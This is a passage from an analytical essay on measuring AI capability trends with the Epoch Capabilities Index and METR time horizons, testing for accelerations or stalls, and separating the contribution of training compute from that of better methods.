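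In an invented example, an easy test has difficulty 0, a hard test has unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 73.1%, so its capability is 1. Model B scores 88.1% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 26.9% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73.1%, so its capability is 4. A and C have no test in common, but B took both tests, which puts A and C on the same scale, with C 3 units ahead. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put C only 2 units ahead.

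An ECI score of 150 means nothing by itself, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI says that a rise from 140 to 150 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 100 to 110, but that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

A single capability score doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Claude models did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

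Each new result changes the whole fit, so existing scores change too. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but in its September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. A test therefore has to specify which version of the index it uses.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, also draws on internal evaluations. The two indices give o1 nearly the same score, but Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the ECI and 169.9 on the AECI. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, the score rose by 19.8 points on the ECI and 27.4 on the AECI. Comparing AECI scores with a trend fitted to the ECI would therefore show an acceleration that came only from switching indices.

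### The break of 2024

Epoch AI's rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others come from its latest analysis. It first detected a change of pace in data from December 2021 to December 2025, using the 17 models that had the highest score so far when they came out. It tested for a break as follows:

1. Fit one straight line to the record scores.
2. Fit two lines that meet at a chosen date. Try 5,000 dates and keep the one that gives the smallest error.
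3. Compare the two descriptions using AIC and BIC, two statistics that reward a close fit and penalise each extra constant. Lower values are better.
4. Repeat the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records.

The best-fitting date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. Two lines fit better than one on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), and did so in about 90% and 80% of the resamples respectively. Epoch AI calculates a factor of 5.7 in favour of the two-line description, which is fairly good evidence but far from conclusive.

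The date and size of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The whole date range falls before the first reasoning models, which counts against the view that those models caused the change.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the trends on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On Epoch AI's latest trend lines, the initial step was almost 5 points. The earlier method required its two lines to meet, so it couldn't reproduce this step and probably had to bend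 its line early to reach the higher level.

A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. Its data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in trend could easily have gone undetected. But the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can apply reinforcement learning easily because computers can check the answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in other areas.

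Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting breaks on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. That rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real data, the method found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below their threshold of 2, so under their own rule they would not have announced the acceleration of 2024. A similar search for stalls would probably raise false alarms about as often.

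### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, the original collection combined three sets of tasks. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems on which experts worked for up to eight hours. METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

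P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. β determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is two hours, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% time horizon.

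*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). The measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raised the implied annual growth from about tenfold to seventeenfold.

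METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to METR having few very long tasks, often with guessed rather than measured human times, and to the best models already solving nearly everything in the collection. The interval spans about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A year-long stall or an extra year's worth of progress could therefore go undetected.

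Cotra's own forecast shows how measurement uncertainty can weaken a test. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low. That is probably right, but the model's interval runs from well below 15 hours to well above 40, so this measurement alone couldn't show whether the model was still below the year-end forecast or already above it.

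A stricter success rate would keep METR's tasks useful for a while longer. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that even Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, was still well below the limit of what METR's tasks can measure at 80% or 95% success. The 80% horizon is shorter, so it falls in a range of task lengths where METR has more tasks.

METR updated the measure in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The longer tasks should make the strongest models easier to measure, but the record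 will still have gaps because METR may measure a model long after its release or not at all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The parties to a test would need an agreement with METR or their own evaluator.

### Anthropic's test for a departure from trend

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, already include a test for acceleration. Anthropic fits a straight line to the AECI scores of earlier models and measures how far a new model lies from it. One line, fitted to eight models, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above it, or less than a month ahead.

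For comparison, Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for the next record on the ECI, and in April 2026 the top of that range was about 4.6 points above the trend. A gap of 5.8 points would fall outside a range that wide and a gap of 1 point well inside it, although the two indices differ.

One high score can't show whether progress has sped up for good or jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Anthropic therefore also fits one line before a chosen model and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. An online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, gives the results for three breakpoints:

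| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Mythos Preview came out only about two months after Opus 4.6, so it determines the last slope almost by itself. Its score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough for it and Anthropic's internal evaluations overlapped little with the public ones. Marcus could reasonably point to a chart showing Mythos close to the ECI trend.

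Results from later models made it more likely that the change was lasting. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a ratio of about 1.7 from a later system card, or about 1.9 with unreleased models included. That agrees with METR's estimate from its study of Anthropic, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* puts at about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

### The same rule run downwards

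To detect a stall, the parties could freeze the line and announce a slowdown once the best model is as far below it as Mythos Preview was above it. If the best model starts on the line, the time this takes depends on how much progress has slowed:

- If progress stops completely, the shortfall grows by 13.6 points a year and reaches 5.8 points after about five months.
- If progress continues at half its old pace, the same shortfall takes about ten months.
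- If progress falls by a third, it takes about fifteen months.

These times ignore measurement error. The result would also bear on scaling only if training compute had kept growing in the meantime.

Epoch AI's range could serve the same purpose. It runs from 166.2 to 176.3 points for a record-setting model released at the end of 2026. A score below the range would mean that progress had fallen behind the trend, and a score above it would mean that progress had run ahead. But the range applies only to models that set a new record, so if progress stopped, there would be no new score to test. The parties therefore need to compare the best score so far with the range on fixed dates, even if no new model has set a record.

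Carrying the record score forward until a new model beats it causes false alarms whenever releases are far apart. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini's record fell below the range in late November 2024, and GPT-5 Pro's did in October 2025. Each alarm ended within three or four weeks, when a new record was set. Neither would have counted under a rule that required the shortfall to last three months. However, Epoch AI fitted the range to the whole series afterwards, so a forecaster at the time would have had a different range.

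The slope ratio can also test for a slowdown, with a ratio of 0.5 as the counterpart of 2. The parties must choose the breakpoint in advance, because a sceptic could otherwise start the second line at an unusually strong model. Suppose the second line starts at Mythos Preview, 5.8 points above the old trend, and a year later the best model is exactly on that trend. The new slope would be 13.6 − 5.8 = 7.8 points a year, little more than half the old one, and the sceptic could announce a slowdown even though the old trend had held.

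A shortage of hard benchmarks can also make progress appear to stall, so the test should count a shortfall only if the best scores on several benchmarks in the index are still between 20% and 80%.

### Does capability have a scale?

Each of these tests assumes that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability. Nobody can check this independently, because capability has no equivalent of the physical theory that makes one degree of temperature the same everywhere on the scale. Whether progress looks steady, accelerating or slowing therefore depends partly on the scale chosen for the index.

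If successive models have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. If the horizons are 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, progress is steady in hours but slowing in doublings. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. Measured in hours, that single update added more capability than all previous AI progress combined, which seems strange. Measured in doublings, it added a little more than one, which seems more sensible but doesn't prove that doublings are the right unit.

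The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve, so the index is less neutral than it looks. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

In METR's data, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

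This correction makes the recent acceleration look larger. By Lee's figures, the best models took 21 months to go from 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 40 minutes (o1), mostly through the easier range. They then took 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours, a range where difficulty rises steadily. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5.3 hours, the horizon doubled three times in 14 months over the harder range, compared with 3.3 times in 21 months over the easier one.

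More troublingly, both measures may share a distortion. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are trained to do. If those benchmarks separate such models more sharply than older tests did, steady progress could appear to speed up. METR's collection has a similar divide between single-step tasks and longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon would then agree about an acceleration around 2024 partly because both had switched to a different kind of task. WeirdML V2 didn't change in this way and showed no acceleration, but that could also be because developers trained their models less for its tasks. It would help to decide between these explanations if the ECI were refitted on a fixed set of benchmarks where models from before and after the apparent acceleration get middling scores.

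The objection weakens claims about how fast AI is "really" improving more than it weakens a falsification test. A forecast that the best model will gain at least 10 ECI points by a given date can fail even if the size of a point is only a convention. A complete stall is also flat on every axis that keeps the models in the same order. But a partial slowdown may appear on one axis and not on another. Someone who predicts half the old pace therefore has to say whether that means half as many points or half as many doublings, and should accept a refutation on that measure even if the prediction would have held on another.

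### Benchmarks and real work

The capability claim is about tasks people care about, but both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its original tasks and ordinary work. The tasks involved no other people or agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few penalized mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times came from a very small and unrepresentative group. Errors in those times could shift every model's horizon by the same factor without affecting the growth rate, but unrealistic tasks could affect both the horizons and their growth rate.

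METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models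 to users.

To compare these figures roughly with METR's chart, we can place each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two success rates. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier, so Naam is right about the size of the gap, though the models and the ways of judging success differ.

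Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate. At 50%, the horizon on OpenAI's work doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. At 80%, the same curves imply a rise from about 13 to 16 minutes, hardly any progress. That calculation extends the curves far beyond the data but is consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. On this evidence, agents have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones. Tests that use time horizons should therefore set a threshold at each success rate.

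Success rates at work can also understate progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which holds the success rate down. A company could avoid this by keeping a fixed set of its own past tasks, running each new model on them, and having the same experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

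## Separating the effect of compute from better methods

A capability index measures how fast models improve, but the frontier-trend claim is about whether they improve in step with training compute. Compute's effect is hard to isolate because methods have improved and data has grown at the same time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, charted OpenAI's compute for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025 beside METR's time horizons for the company's models. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. This is weaker evidence that compute drives capability than it may seem, because OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially, by about 1.6 times a year, and would form a straight line on the same chart.

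A long, steady rise in both training compute and capability is poor evidence of how much compute contributes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capability index rises by 10 points a year while training compute grows fourfold a year. Compute might account for all 10 points, 5 of them or none, and each possibility fits the past equally well. The expected results differ only in years when compute departs from its usual growth. If compute did not grow for a year, the index would rise by 0 points in the first case, 5 in the second and 10 in the third.

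### Effective compute

Researchers often express better methods as the compute they save. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a score that took the old method 3 × 10^24, it is three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. Suppose a laboratory trained its flagship model with 10^25 FLOP last year and uses 4 × 10^25 this year, with methods that are three times as efficient. Effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times, so the new model should perform like one trained with last year's methods on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where compute accounts for ln 4 / ln 12, or 56%, of the growth and better methods account for the other 44%.

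The definition in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies by the improvement in hardware, measured in operations per dollar, because it starts from a developer's spending. If spending doubles and each dollar buys twice as many operations, compute in FLOP has already grown fourfold, so multiplying that figure by the hardware gain would count the gain twice.

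Effective compute can also make the frontier-trend claim impossible to refute. If a new model does worse than expected, a believer can conclude that efficiency grew less than expected, and if it does better, that efficiency grew more. Capability then always matches effective compute, because the efficiency figure is adjusted to make them match. A fair test needs an efficiency figure that doesn't depend on the new model's results. For example, a laboratory could measure efficiency on small models trained with each recipe and register the ratio before anyone tests the new flagship.

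### Estimating the efficiency gain

Most published estimates are inferred from models that have already been trained. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to its index scores and training compute figures for frontier models to estimate how much of the gains came from more compute and how much from better software. This method can separate the two only to the extent that some models used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their time. Otherwise, we can't use the data to distinguish between the three accounts in the example above.

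Whitfill and colleagues used a second source of information to get around this. In rounded figures, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and the developers trained all the sizes in a family with nearly the same methods. Within a family, the time horizon rises as roughly the 0.45th power of training compute, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.
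2. Across all developers, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is 3.3 times a year. At the rate found within families, compute alone would have had to grow almost 14 times a year to achieve that.
3. Training compute actually grew about fourfold a year. Better methods must have supplied the rest, a factor of about 3.5.

As a formula:

efficiency growth = (horizon growth)^(1/γ) / (compute growth)

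Here γ is the exponent from the first step, and the growth figures are factors per year. The result is very sensitive to γ. With the same growth figures, a γ of 0.35 would put the efficiency gain at nearly 8 times a year, and a γ of 0.6 would put it below 2. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5 times a year has a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. They note that it closely matches an earlier estimate that left out the later training stages, but the interval is too wide for the agreement to prove much.

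Estimates also depend on how researchers measure performance. Many early studies used pretraining loss, which misses the gains from reinforcement learning that separate o3 from GPT-4o. A survey described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) therefore defined effective compute by how a hypothetical panel of experts would compare the economic value of models, using benchmarks and other evidence. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%.

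A small difference in performance can also correspond to a large difference in compute. Fogelson and colleagues consider a task that a model completes only if it gets T tokens in a row right. If L is the gap between the model's loss and the loss floor, the model gets each token right with probability of about e^(−L) and all T tokens right with probability of about e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate is about L × T, so halving the error rate means halving the gap. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, that takes about 90 times the compute, so a training trick that halved the error rate would count as a 90-fold gain in efficiency. This figure assumes an exponent of about 0.154. It would be 59 with an exponent of 0.17 and 141 with an exponent of 0.14.

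### Only seven models have both figures

All of these estimates require models with known compute and known capability, and few frontier models have both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would pass certain milestones, but public data couldn't support the forecast, so it became an audit of the data. The audit covers 62 notable systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026. Of the systems, 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

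| Public figure | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

No closed system from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate, so nobody can use this record to check whether that year's leading models improved in step with compute. Companies choose whether to disclose compute, and their disclosure practices have changed over time, so an analyst can't treat the figures as missing at random. The seven complete cases are also close together in time. Costa can draw a smooth line through them but doesn't read it as a scaling law, because methods, data and effort per task also changed from one model to the next.

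Evaluators could fill one gap cheaply by running METR's tasks on open-weight models, whose compute is known. This would provide dozens of models with both known compute and METR results, instead of seven, though it wouldn't reveal the compute behind the best closed models. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models.

Costa also compared the time horizons of seven systems measured on both METR's original task collection and the version from January 2026. Each doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so an eightfold improvement on the old tasks becomes a twelvefold one on the new tasks. If the new version had only multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a doubling on the old version would still be a doubling on the new one. The 1.21 figure is in line with METR's revision of the estimated doubling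 time from 109 to 89 days, a ratio of 1.22. Someone who joined old measurements to new ones without a correction could mistake part of this difference for faster progress.

The second comparison used six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope is 0.98 in logits, so the new test looks like a more difficult version of the old one. But the slope is 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in log scores. The same twelve scores can support opposite conclusions about whether the tests are interchangeable, depending on the scale. Costa treats this comparison as a stress test because MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of answer choices.

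Neither comparison is precise. With so few systems, the method has an 80% chance of detecting a mismatch only if the slope is off by about 25%. Detecting a 10% mismatch would take roughly 23 to 31 systems that had taken both versions. Anyone running a long-term test of scaling should therefore plan in advance which models will take both versions, and choose models that range from weak to strong.

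The record also depends heavily on METR's time-horizon programme, which is the source of 52 of the 71 quantitative results. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having 1.85 equally large sources. The 52 results share tasks and scoring rules, so an error in either would affect all of them, and their likelihood ratios can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

Costa chose which systems to include and lists four known systems that the analysis omits, so the percentages describe this sample, not the whole field. The companies presumably have far more complete private records, but these don't help outsiders.

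### Capability runs ahead of training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up further as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Omitting reinforcement learning therefore can't explain the low figure, whereas GPT-5's compute looked low partly because the estimates covered only pretraining.

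McCandlish's limit is low compared with a rough projection from GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Forethought's estimate. If frontier compute had grown fourfold a year for the three years after GPT-4's release, the largest runs of early 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 times the limit. But the word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If so, the statement doesn't cover the models that matter most for the frontier-trend claim.

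According to 机器之心, Kaplan argued in Anthropic's essay on pretraining loss that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains, so total training compute is a much worse guide to capability than loss is. A company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Kaplan added that compute may still be the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

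If "compute" means the compute used in a single training run, both statements count against the frontier-trend claim, because capability rose more than the trend predicted. If it means all the compute the company uses for research, they settle little. Neither statement is evidence against the loss claim or the capability claim, since the training recipe changed and a larger run with the new recipe might have done better still. They don't refute the returns claim either, because a company that trains a model cheaply may have spent heavily on learning how to do it.

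The same pattern had appeared by 2025. That year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% within the year. They attributed this and similar gains to reasoning models, and noted that the gains had come largely without larger training runs.

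METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, provides the most detailed evidence. METR staff examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including training compute, scores of unreleased models and about 15 interviews. According to extracts quoted by thezvi, scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which METR calls very uncertain, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

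METR ruled out compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute may still have been contributing to progress. Suppose, with an invented split, that the index used to rise by 14 points a year, 8 from compute and 6 from methods. If the pace doubles to 28 points while compute keeps contributing 8, methods must now contribute 20, more than three times as much as before, and they account for the whole increase.

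The change looks even larger in terms of effective compute. If effective compute used to grow 12 times a year, as in the first example, and each index point always takes the same multiple of effective compute, then doubling the pace requires growth of 12 × 12 = 144 times a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36 times a year instead of three. Efficiency may have grown that fast, or each index point may now take a smaller increase in effective compute. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers mostly tasks that are easy to check. Infobae reports another METR caveat, that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

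Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and says that a full account would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The finding about training compute still deserves considerable weight, because METR saw the internal compute figures, takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, and expressed more confidence in this finding than in its estimate of what AI had contributed. Like the statements about 10^26 FLOP, the finding is relevant to the frontier-trend claim, and it applies to one company.

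Google DeepMind described its own progress quite differently. Decrypt reported in October 2026 (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*) that the company saw no significant acceleration and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and greater organisational investment. The frontier-trend claim predicts this result, since the model that got extra compute also got extra capability. The result supports the capability claim only a little, because nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the two causes. In November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which fits poorly with the October account.

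The two companies' accounts can both be true, since one may have found better methods while the other bought more chips. An index of the best model from any company would then mix the effects of methods and compute, and its relation to compute would change whenever the lead passed from one company to the other. A test of the frontier-trend claim should therefore follow each company separately.

### Several sizes, one recipe

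Comparing models from one family that differ only in size is the simplest way to isolate the effect of compute, and it tests the capability claim directly. In the Llama and Qwen data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute ranged over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope, shared by both families and several benchmarks, explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. If extra compute had stopped helping, time horizon would have levelled off at the highest levels of compute.

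The trend did flatten slightly. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest model had little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a run that balanced model size and data well would have needed to reach each model's loss. With that correction, the shared slope explained 95% of the variation. A curve that allows the benefit of compute to shrink at larger scales explained 97%, so some flattening may be real.

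These percentages are based on 30 data points from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They had Llama's horizons measured directly, but with less care than METR usually takes. A stronger test would use a new family with many sizes, a constant ratio of text to parameters, and a predicted slope registered in advance. The developer also couldn't train the small models on the large models' output, because the small models would then benefit from compute that isn't counted in their own totals.

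### Running an old recipe again

A family of models trained with one recipe shows the effect of compute under that recipe. To find out how much of the progress between two generations came from compute and how much from better methods, a laboratory would have to train models with each generation's recipe at both compute scales. The table gives invented index scores.

| Recipe | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
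|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 110 |
| New | 106 | 120 |

Normally the public sees only the old small model and the new large one, and knows that the score rose from 100 to 120. The other two runs, the old recipe at large scale and the new recipe at small scale, show where the 20 points came from. Tenfold compute added 10 points under the old recipe and 14 under the new one, so compute accounts for either 50% or 70% of the rise, depending on which change we count first. The efficiency gain also depends on scale. At the old recipe's rate of 10 points per tenfold compute, switching to the new recipe is equivalent to using about 4 times the compute at the small scale and 10 times at the large scale. If real methods behave like this, an efficiency figure from small experiments will be too low for the frontier.

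Training a large model with the old recipe is expensive and would give the company an outdated model. A small model trained with the new recipe costs much less and still shows how much the new methods help at small scale and how much compute helps under the new recipe. Only the interaction between methods and compute remains unknown.

### The best score at a given compute

Thousands of open-weight models provide a rough substitute for this experiment, because developers have returned to the same amounts of compute with newer methods. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a developer could hope to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, once the later training stages are complete. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested over 2,000 more models. For each of six benchmarks, they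 fitted an S-shaped curve that lies above 98% of the models at each level of compute. They then checked whether the curve from one period still fitted the models released in the next.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These four test broad knowledge, graduate-level science and several kinds of reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve. Results on instruction following also shifted, though less, and mostly in the earliest comparison. When Zhang and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

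The relative contribution of compute and better methods differs between tasks. On MMLU-Pro, base models score close to the curve before any later training, and large models keep a clear advantage. The best recent models with 13 billion parameters can reach about 52% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 94% on the mathematics test. A single efficiency factor would therefore be too high for MMLU-Pro and too low for mathematics. This helps to explain why capability seems to have grown so much faster than compute at Anthropic, since mathematics and programming count heavily in capability indices.

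The mathematics results also suggest that methods and scale interact. The curve rose mainly at the high-compute end, and small models gained little. That resembles the invented table, where the new recipe helped the large model more.

This check can show that capability is running ahead of compute, but it would barely register capability falling behind, which a falsification test needs to detect. The curve should lie above 98% of models, so even if every new model fell far below it, the error would be only two percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues would count as stable. Their second measure accounts for distance from the curve, but weights a score below it only about a fiftieth as heavily as one above it. Testing for a stall would require a second curve through the middle of the distribution, or a check that the curve still rises with compute among the newest models.

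The compute figures also cover only the pretraining of the base model. If a model gained its mathematical ability from long reinforcement learning, the compute used for that training is not counted, so some of the apparent gain from better methods may come from uncounted compute.

### A slowdown as a natural experiment

If compute growth slowed sharply while research continued, the three accounts from the start of this section would finally make different predictions. Whitfill and colleagues work out what to expect with a model that has two equations. The first is

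Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of current methods, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes where better methods come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much those experiments help, and a positive β means that improvements get harder to find as methods get better. Efficiency, A, can keep growing at a steady rate only if E grows fast enough to offset this. In the long run, the growth rate of A is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of E.

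If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate g, and F is a power law with exponent γ, the equations combine into

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The time horizon then grows in proportion to research compute, and if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. (Halving the growth rate means, for example, that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling.)

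The model changes the meaning of the split between compute and methods, because better methods also depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, a fourfold annual increase in experiment compute would make methods 3.7 times as efficient each year. Better methods would then be largely a product of compute, and a company that stopped buying chips would lose both sources of progress. A version of the frontier-trend claim that counts all research compute could therefore still hold even if single training runs stopped growing.

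Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under these projections, AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. If the benefit of compute also shrinks with scale, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data may indicate, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

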